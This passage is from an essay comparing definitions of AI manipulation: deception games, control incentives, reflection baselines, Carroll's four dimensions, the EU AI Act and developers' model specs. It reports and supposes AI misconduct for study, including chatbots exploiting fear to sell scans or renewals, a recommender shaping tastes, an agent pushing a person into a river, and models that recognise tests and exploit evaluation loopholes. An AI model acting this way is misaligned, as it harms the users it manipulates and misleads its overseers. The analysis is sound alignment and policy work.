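- S *deceives* T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

A weak S that defends meets all three conditions for deception. First, T falsely believes that S is strong, because T holds back, as it would if it could see that S was strong, but would attack if it could see that S was weak. Second, S defends in order to prevent an attack, because if T were certain to hold back, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. Third, S does not believe that it is strong.

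This definition covers deception without false statements, since nobody in the game says anything. But the conditions, as Sahbane and colleagues state them, don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wants a coat because a friend wrongly told him it was wool. The sales assistant knows it is polyester and talks him into buying it by praising the fit. She meets all three conditions, though most people would say she took advantage of his mistake rather than deceived him. The definition also misses influence that doesn't involve a false belief, such as an open guilt trip or a true but frightening advertisement.

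Researchers have since extended the games. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) adds uncertainty about what causes what, and *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) adds players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. The second seems useful for studying con artists, who must track what their victims suspect.

### Rewards for changing people

Instead of checking what a system does, developers can check what its training rewards. A *causal influence diagram* uses the same kinds of node to represent a single decision-maker. Write A for the system's action, Z for some feature of a person, such as their tastes or political views, and U for the system's reward. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over Z if, even when it acts as well as it can,

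E[U with Z = Z(a)] ≠ E[U] for some action a.

Here E means the expected value, and Z(a) is what Z would have been if the system had done a. In words, the system's expected reward would change if Z changed but the action's other effects stayed the same. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced this definition and notes that it is close to the idea of intention. Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the action through the person to the reward (A → Z → U).

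Suppose a video service gets 1 point per click and must choose between showing a man a gardening video and an angry political one. He is 50% likely to click on either. The angry video would give him a taste for more, raising the chance of a click tomorrow to 90%, while the gardening video would leave it at 50%. Over the two days, the service can expect 1.4 points if it shows the angry video and 1.0 if it shows the gardening video, so it has an incentive to change his tastes.

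Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this incentive without saying which tastes are good. They call a feature of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate feature had developed as it would have under some default action, ā:

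score(a) = E[U after action a, with Z = Z(ā)].

If the gardening video is the default, both videos score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the service gains nothing by changing the man's tastes.

A path-specific objective does not stop a system from responding to changes it did not seek. In one simulation, an agent could take a long path to an ice cream for 1 point or a short path for 10, but a person was blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long path, but if a random error made it push the person in, it then took the short one.

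The method does not prevent side effects either. If the man were 55% likely to click on the angry video today, that video would score 1.05, and the service would show it and change his tastes anyway. In a recommendation system simulated by Farquhar and colleagues, the new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, and nobody has a general way to prove that.

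Control incentives are also far too common to define manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that picks maths exercises to improve pupils' results. The program has an incentive to change what pupils believe about maths, and it would be useless without that incentive.

Sahbane and colleagues showed a drawback of removing such an incentive in a second game. The target had to guess a number that only the signaller could see. Reporting the number honestly usually gave the signaller the highest reward, but one time in ten it could gain more by misreporting. When they cut the link between the signaller's report and the target's guess during training, the signaller learned neither to lie nor to help. They then tried a *shield*, which tests each new policy for deception and rejects any that fails. With the shield,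 the signaller learned to report honestly. The shield has to check every possible state of the game, which is easy with six states but may be impossible in realistic settings.

### Comparing people with what they would have been

A test for deception cannot identify bad changes in what people want, and removing the incentive to change their wants also blocks good changes. Max Harms suggested a stopgap in 2024, which was to compare a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, and to penalise any difference. His formula is

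manipulation(π) = (1 + L) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the person might have under π. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. L is the amount of power the person loses, where power means roughly how far their actions get them what they value. If they lose none, L is 0.

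Suppose an AI truthfully tells a patient that she has a year to live. Without the AI, there is an 80% chance that she would still care most about her career and a 20% chance that she would care most about her family. After the news, the chances are 30% and 70%. Harms does not specify a similarity measure, but a simple one is the overlap between the two distributions, which here is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If she loses no power, the AI's manipulation score is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. A lie that changed her values equally would get the same score, unless it also reduced her power.

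Most medical facts would get a much lower score because they change people's plans and not their basic values, a distinction Harms drew in his reply to Byrnes. A patient who learns that grapefruit interferes with his medicine stops wanting it for breakfast but still wants to be well. The stopgap therefore penalises honest information only when it changes what someone cares about most deeply. Byrnes reports that Harms himself called this "a bad choice" because it discourages even a conversation about the history of philosophy that people would be glad to have had.

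The formula has other odd results. An AI that locked someone in a room without changing their values would get a positive score because the person lost power, although this is force rather than manipulation. The AI would also be penalised for helping someone resist a propagandist who would have changed their values if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed that this second case was a problem when a reader raised it, and suggested comparing values over a very short period, as if the AI had frozen for a minute.

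In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) proposed training AI systems on a formal measure of corrigibility, roughly how readily they let people correct and control them. But Harms later found that an AI maximizing his 2024 measure of power could score well by making the world terrible, and he recommended discarding the formalism.

### Comparing people with what they would become

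Byrnes considers another baseline, which is what a person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. An AI manipulates people if it pushes them away from that conclusion, and counsels them if it pushes them towards it. In symbols, let V* be the person's values after ideal reflection, and let d be the distance between two sets of values. An influence that changes the person's values from V₀ to V₁ is manipulative if

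d(V₁, V*) > d(V₀, V*).

By this standard, the patient's diagnosis is not manipulation if it brings her closer to what she would care about on reflection. But a lie or a subliminal message that moved her values in the same direction would not count as manipulation either. The definition comes closest to capturing corrupted deliberation. It covers deception and covertness only when they move people away from what they would care about on reflection.

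V* may also not exist. Byrnes asks whether people might go mad if they reflected forever, and whether they would be happy with the result. A commenter on his post gives an example in which the order of someone's experiences matters. Each experience makes the person care more about cats or more about dogs. The first shifts the balance by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. All the later shifts add up to only 1/2, so they can at most cancel the first. Someone who started out neutral and met a charming cat first would never come to prefer dogs, so whoever chose the order would largely choose the result.

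The commenter was explaining, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that does not need a single end point. The AI would consider all the future selves that its possible actions could produce, and act only if they approved on the whole. Suppose an advertisement could make anyone want a world full of paperclips. Most of the future selves would not have seen the advertisement, and would reject it once the AI told them where it led. It is hard to decide how much weight each future self should get. Equal weights would keep the person in the example neutral between cats and dogs, but other weights would favour one or the other.

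Other attempts to handle changing values have run into similar problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person with a reward function R_θ, where θ is their current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same event can then be bad under the person's old reward function and good under the new one. The dying patient might have rated leaving her job as a disaster before the diagnosis and as a relief afterwards. The paper compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

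### Indifference to what people end up wanting

An AI could also give people relevant information without optimizing for what they end up wanting. In an influence diagram, no path would lead from its action through the person's wants to its reward. One way to achieve this is to use a path-specific objective that treats those wants as delicate. Byrnes thinks the idea fits people's intuitions about manipulation well.

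He objects that nobody can explain something new and surprising without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants AI systems to discover important truths, including some about alignment, and explain them to people. To do this, a system would have to notice where people were confused and plan how to help. It would then be optimizing for what people believe, which affects what they want.

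One commenter replied that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still rejected it out of prejudice, the AI would not press them further. This seems workable in many cases, such as when a doctor checks that a patient understands the reasons for an operation without trying to make him agree to it. The approach is harder to apply to a mathematical proof, because someone who fully understands a valid proof will usually accept its conclusion.

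Another commenter would usually let an AI influence people's beliefs only about the question they asked, and the AI should not consider what those beliefs might lead to. If it was worried about a decision, it could leave a note explaining why, but it should not frame its answer to get a different result. Neither reply guarantees that the explanation is true, since, as someone else pointed out, a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants listeners to understand.

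Indifference concerns only the system's motive, so it would rule out an AI that frightens people because fear leads them to buy things, but not one that frightens them by accident.

### Four dimensions instead of one definition

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition. They describe four dimensions of manipulation and discuss how to measure each:

- *Incentives:* whether changing people increases the system's reward in training. Influence diagrams can help to show this, but it is often unclear what to include in them. An incentive is also not strictly necessary, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by a fluke.
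- *Intent:* whether the system behaves as if it were planning to influence people. Researchers could change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.
- *Covertness:* how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may make them more likely to say yes.
- *Harm:* whether people are worse off than they would otherwise have been. This again requires a baseline.

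For a social media feed, the baseline could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform. People's views would also change under each of these, perhaps for the worse, so choosing a baseline involves judging which changes matter.

Carroll and colleagues include covertness among their four candidate components of manipulation, but treat deception as a special case of manipulation and bypassing reason as one possible kind of harm. They think covertness is probably necessary, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their framework to European law, treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, because some manipulation, such as an open guilt trip, isn't covert.

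Some of the most prominent recent work still defines manipulation in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues define it as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. An open guilt trip would not be manipulation under the first description but might be under the second, depending on what counts as subverting autonomy.

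### One conversation under each definition

Suppose a clinic's chatbot earns a reward for every heart scan it sells. Rosa tells it that her father died of a heart attack and she lies awake worrying. The chatbot has learned that stories sell more scans to anxious people than statistics do, so it tells her several true stories about people her age who died without warning. It also gives her accurate figures, which show that a scan is unlikely to help her, but it doesn't mention its reward. Rosa understands the figures but is so frightened that she books a scan. She would have booked it even if she had known about the reward, but after calm reflection she would have decided against it.

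| Definition | Does the chatbot meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | No | Rosa does not act on a false belief |
| Control incentive | Yes | Her fear leads to a booking, which earns a reward |
| Difference from an inactive AI, counting all wants | Yes | She would not otherwise have wanted a scan |
| Difference from an inactive AI, counting only basic values | No, unless fear reduces her power | She wanted to stay healthy all along |
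| Movement away from ideal reflection | Yes, if reflection has a definite result | She would have declined the scan |
| Lack of indifference | Yes | The reward depends on her wanting a scan |
| Carroll's four dimensions | Incentive and covertness, yes; intent, probably; harm, depends on the baseline | The chatbot hides its aim and has learned which stories sell |

The definitions of computability all picked out the same functions of whole numbers, but these definitions classify the same conversation differently. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, since Ward and colleagues set out to define only deception. But the comparison with an inactive AI, the comparison with ideal reflection, and the indifference proposal are all meant to distinguish good from bad influence on what people want.

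The reflection and indifference tests give the same result in Rosa's case only because of the chatbot's reward. Suppose a charity's chatbot, which earned nothing from bookings, told her the same stories because she asked for them, and she booked the same scan. The chatbot would still fail the reflection test, which depends only on where Rosa ends up, but it would pass the indifference test. Adjusting the definitions' thresholds could not make the results match in every case, because the reflection test depends on facts about Rosa and the indifference test depends on facts about the chatbot's training.

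## Does alignment need one definition of manipulation or several?

Lawmakers and AI developers are already addressing manipulation, although philosophers still disagree about it. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What European law separates

Article 5 of the Act contains two relevant bans. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets both, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

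For point (a) to apply, four things must all be true:

- someone puts the AI system on the market or uses it;
- the system uses at least one of the three kinds of technique;
- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

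Point (b) has the same structure but does not require that people's ability to make informed decisions be impaired, because the Commission assumes that this ability is already reduced in the groups point (b) protects. Flashing images too briefly for shoppers to notice could fall under (a), and targeting older people's reduced mental capacity to sell them insurance could fall under (b). If both seem to apply, authorities choose the one that matches the main feature of the case.

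The harm condition excludes many cases. For example, a chatbot could use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking without breaking either rule, because any discomfort would be temporary and outweighed by the health benefit.

Neither ban requires the manipulation to be intentional or hidden. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they win approval from the people who rate its answers. The Commission says that manipulation is usually covert, but that point (a) also covers influence that people notice and cannot resist. An AI system that openly used guilt trips could therefore break the law if the guilt trips did enough harm.

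The categories overlap. The guidelines count misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, as a subliminal technique. They also describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, although a separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission explains it as influence that undermines people's autonomy and free choice. This is close to the everyday idea of manipulation, so one of the Act's categories roughly covers the whole concept that lawmakers had divided.

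Article 5 gained two more bans on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). They cover AI systems that generate or "manipulate" child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Here "manipulate" means altering an image, so the word is merely ambiguous, like "bank", with one meaning in these bans and another in point (a).

### What developers separate

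In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Deception and hidden aims conflict most directly with honesty and transparency, while bypassing someone's reason or exploiting their fears conflicts more with human agency.

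The version in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a year earlier, had explicitly ruled out using the company's models for manipulation and had listed undermining human autonomy as a separate item.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead start from a single idea, that manipulation is influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Exploiting biases and misrepresenting information are two ways of doing this, and deception is a special case. They also distinguish two harms. Manipulation always involves *process harm*, which is damage to the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes *outcome harm* only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is against their interests.

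The table shows where each of the four components fits. The entries for OpenAI are inferences from what its values mean.

| Component | EU AI Act | OpenAI's values | DeepMind's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Named as a technique | Honesty and transparency | Special case of manipulation |
| Covert influence | Typical, but required only for subliminal techniques | Honesty and transparency | Merged into a general idea of subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy |
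| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Separate ban for some groups; otherwise part of "manipulative techniques" | Human agency | One way of circumventing reason |
| Bypassing reason | Subliminal techniques, and impaired decisions in point (a) | Human agency | The central idea |

These choices partly reflect what each document is for. One helps a court decide whether to fine a company, and another guides a model's next reply. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to test a model before its release, when they could observe its behaviour but not the harm it would do later.

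### A subscription and a medical warning

Suppose Denise pays €90 a year to keep her photographs with an online backup service. She has told the service's AI assistant that she dreads losing the pictures of her late husband. When her subscription is about to end, the assistant tells her that the company wants her to renew, and that it has chosen its messages because of what she said about her husband. It then sends her five true stories about people who lost every picture of someone they loved. It also tells her, accurately, that she can download all her photographs for free. Denise understands this but is too frightened to rely on it, so she renews. On calm reflection, she would have downloaded the pictures and cancelled.

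Owen has chest pain and plans to sleep it off. A health service's assistant says openly that it wants him to call an ambulance. It tells him truthfully that he may be having a heart attack and that some people die because they wait until morning. When he hesitates, it tells him again. He is frightened and calls an ambulance.

| Component | Denise's subscription | Owen's chest pain |
|---|---|---|
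| Deception | No | No |
| Covert influence | No | No |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes, because the assistant uses her fear to move her away from what she would choose on reflection | No, because on reflection he would want to call |
| Bypassing reason | Disputed, because she deliberates, but fear distorts the result | No, because his fear fits the danger |

Deception and covertness are the easiest components to check, but they do not distinguish the two conversations. A program that looked for frightening language would flag both. The conversations differ in whether the fear is proportionate to the danger and in what each person would choose on reflection. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to judge what is in Denise's and Owen's interests, however many definitions of manipulation they use.

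Article 5 probably does not cover Denise's case. Losing €90 is unlikely to count as significant harm, and the Commission says point (b) does not cover states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. Grief is presumably excluded too. Consumer law might still protect her, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues could count the stories as manipulation without showing that Denise lost anything, provided the assistant was circumventing her reasoning.

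### The case for one definition

A list of kinds of manipulation can leave some out. The Commission's original proposal for point (a) covered only subliminal techniques, and lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers noticed that gap by reading a draft, but an AI system in training can find one by trial and error, and its developers may not notice.

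Suppose a developer measured all four components perfectly and penalised each, but still rewarded the backup assistant for renewals. Nagging scores low on all four, so the assistant might learn to nag. Learning to nag would be an example of Goodhart's law applied to a list of measures. Byrnes compares a similar worry to the "Nearest Unblocked Strategy" problem, in which a system that cannot use its preferred method turns to the closest one still available. The developer could add pressure to the list, but it might still have gaps nobody had thought of.

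A single principle might also help a model deal with new tactics. Someone who understands why lying and preying on fear are both wrong can often recognise a trick they have never seen. OpenAI says it organises its Model Spec around values for a similar reason, because models must use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

Whether a model learns the intended principle depends partly on its training examples. If every example of manipulation were a scam involving lies, secrecy and a lonely victim, "do not lie" would fit the examples as well as any deeper principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. To teach a single principle, developers would need examples like Denise's, in which some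 components of manipulation are present and others are absent. They would have to distinguish the components to write such examples, even if the model never saw the list.

Another argument for a single definition is that training needs one verdict, because the system usually learns from a single number. But that number can combine several measures, and the method of combining them matters. If the penalty is the sum of the four scores, a model can lower its deception score by 0.3 and raise its exploitation score by 0.3 without changing its penalty. If the developer instead rejects any answer that scores above 0.1 on any component, the higher exploitation score gets the answer rejected. Training therefore needs a rule for combining scores, but not a single definition of manipulation. However, whoever chooses the rule must decide how bad a small lie is compared with a mild use of fear, and a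 good unifying account could help with that.

### The case for several

Separate definitions help developers find the right remedy. Developers can correct an assistant's false claims or disclose its hidden aims, but neither would have helped Denise, because the assistant made no false claims and had already disclosed its aim. Preventing the assistant from using what she said about her husband might have helped. Developers who learned only that the assistant was "manipulative" would not have known which of these remedies to try.

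The components also need different tests. Researchers can test for false claims by comparing a model's statements with the facts, and for covertness by comparing what users believe about the model's aims with its actual aims. Exploitation is harder to test for, because researchers could give a model information about an imaginary user's fears and see whether its messages change, but they would still have to judge whether the changes serve the user.

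A single manipulation score can hide a change for the worse. Suppose a model lies in 8 of every 1,000 conversations and exploits someone's fear in another 2. After retraining, it lies in 1 and exploits fear in 8. The total has fallen from 10 to 9, but the model now exploits fear four times as often.

Lawyers have their own reason to want several definitions, because a court needs elements that someone can prove. An investigator can show that a video contained an image too brief to notice, or that a chatbot impersonated a customer's son. Showing that a company "manipulated" its customers is harder if judges disagree about what the word means. The Commission says authorities should interpret Article 5's bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

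Dividing the concept still leaves the hardest question, which is what the person would have chosen on reflection. We need to answer it to decide whether the assistant exploited Denise's fear, and the answer would also help to show whether fear corrupted her deliberation. Deception and covertness do not depend on that answer, but they can be harmless, as at a surprise party, so a regulator needs a further test to decide which cases matter, such as the AI Act's test of significant harm.

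### Leaving it to human judgement

Some people would rely on human judgement instead of a fixed definition. Byrnes describes an AI system that learns an overall sense of which interactions people consider good, both in general and for the person it is dealing with, and behaves accordingly. The hope is that it would avoid manipulation without a separate rule. He expects this to seem like the obvious solution to people who work on language models, but he sees it as giving up on an exact definition.

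In the comments on his post, Byrnes adds that such a system would keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would bother them. If the system bothered them anyway, it would work out how to do better next time. He says many people regard this as the default plan, but he doesn't say that anyone knows how to build such a system.

Human judgement has advantages. Most people would see the difference between Denise's case and Owen's without a definition, and many would object to nagging even though it is not on the list. People can also take consent into account. For example, the Commission does not regard a language course that uses subliminal techniques as manipulative if the students know about the techniques and freely choose to take part.

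But human reviewers can disagree about hard cases, as they did in the DeepMind experiments. Even if they all agreed, their standards could shift. Suppose they get used to each year's messages and accept ones that are 5% more alarming the next year. Nobody would notice much change from one year to the next, but after 14 years the messages would be nearly twice as alarming (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

Byrnes fears that an AI system could cause such a shift. Even a system that wanted not to manipulate people might regard its influence as "helpful counsel". He is discussing future brain-like AI here and offers no opinion about language models.

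Developers could look for drift by asking new reviewers to judge a fixed set of old conversations, then comparing their verdicts with the original ones. This would show whether standards had changed, but not whether they had got worse, since people's standards sometimes improve. Measuring individual components of manipulation would also help. If reviewers rated a model less manipulative every year while its rate of false claims kept rising, developers would have reason to check the reviewers' standards.

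### What different tasks need

For *training*, an umbrella term with named parts seems best. The developer could give the model a general principle, score each part separately and set a limit for it. A defender of a single definition would object that the model may learn to satisfy the four scorers and ignore the principle. The developer could check for this by testing the model on tactics that none of the scorers covers, such as nagging, and keeping those tests out of training. If the model nagged whenever nagging worked, it would not have learned the principle.

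*Evaluation before release* calls for several definitions, because evaluators need to know what a model does as well as whether it does something wrong. They also need to measure propensity and efficacy separately, since the DeepMind experiments found that more manipulative tactics did not reliably produce more influence. Akbulut and colleagues argue against limiting such tests to significant harm, because researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, they also want to detect less serious harms, and small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

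Deception also matters at this stage because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its low scores on the other components mean little. The Commission lists suspending bad behaviour during an evaluation as an example of a deceptive technique.

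Tests for named tactics find only those tactics, so evaluators could also ask some testers to talk to the model freely and report anything they consider manipulative. Because these testers would rely on the everyday meaning of the word, their reports may reveal kinds of manipulation missing from the list.

In *monitoring*, a company checks real conversations after release, and a longer list of components to test for produces more false alarms. Suppose the company runs a test for each of the four components, and each test wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. If the tests' errors are independent, at least one test will flag about 7.8% of harmless conversations (1 − 0.98⁴).

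| Rule for flagging a conversation | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| One test with a 2% false-alarm rate | 2% |
| Any of four tests, each with a 2% rate | 7.8% |
| Any of four tests, each with a 0.5% rate | 2% |
| At least two of four tests, each with a 2% rate | 0.23% |

If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, then 100,000 conversations include 100 manipulative ones and 99,900 harmless ones. Flagging a conversation when any of the four tests detects manipulation would produce about 7,800 false alarms, compared with about 2,000 for the single test. The company could reduce false alarms by making each test stricter, but the tests would then miss more real cases. It could instead require two tests to detect manipulation before flagging a conversation, but that might miss Denise's, in which only one component is clearly present.

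The arithmetic does not prove that a single definition is better than several. The tests' errors probably overlap, because a harmless conversation about illness might trigger the tests for both fear and distorted reasoning. If all four tests flagged exactly the same harmless conversations, the false-alarm rate would stay at 2%. A single test for everything that counts as manipulation might also have a much higher error rate than a test for false claims alone.

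A company could use the four tests to select conversations and then have a person judge each one as a whole. This again treats manipulation as an umbrella term with named components. If 7,800 false alarms are too many to read, the company could review only a random sample. It could still estimate how common each component was, but it would miss most individual cases.

For *law*, several definitions and a threshold for harm work best. People who favour a broader rule can point to gaps such as loneliness. An AI companion that kept lonely adults paying by making them afraid of being alone would not fall under point (b) for that reason alone, though the Commission says point (a) may cover it. The vague phrase "purposefully manipulative" is useful because it can cover cases that the more specific terms miss. But companies cannot be sure in advance what it covers, which matters because the fines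 are high.

The newest bans show another way to write elements that can be proved. Under the conditions Jarovsky quotes, they cover providers whose systems were not meant to produce the banned images if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can test this by trying to produce the images. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that impersonate customers' relatives. A rule against exploiting fear would be harder to write, because the outcome depends on the person as well as the system, and an inspector should not test for it by frightening vulnerable people.

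*Theory of much more capable systems* has the greatest need for a single exact definition. If manipulation had a True Name, developers might be able to prove that a system avoided it even when using tactics nobody had foreseen. Byrnes would object that there is probably no such definition to find, and he doubts that several ways of avoiding the problem would work:

- *Limiting the AI's impact.* An AI system could avoid actions with unusually large effects, since changing someone's goals tends to have them. But good advice can change people's goals too.
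- *Protecting people's agency.* On one technical account, called Vingean agency, an agent is something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. But someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent in this sense if they pursued paperclips cleverly enough.
- *Keeping the AI bad at manipulation.* An AI system might be a brilliant engineer with no social skills. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable system would eventually acquire them.

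Theorists may therefore have to define the components one at a time, probably starting with deception, which has the most developed mathematics. A proof that a system never deceives anyone would be valuable, but the system could still influence people in other ways, as Denise's assistant did when it got her to renew without deceiving her. A more capable system could make more use of these other methods.
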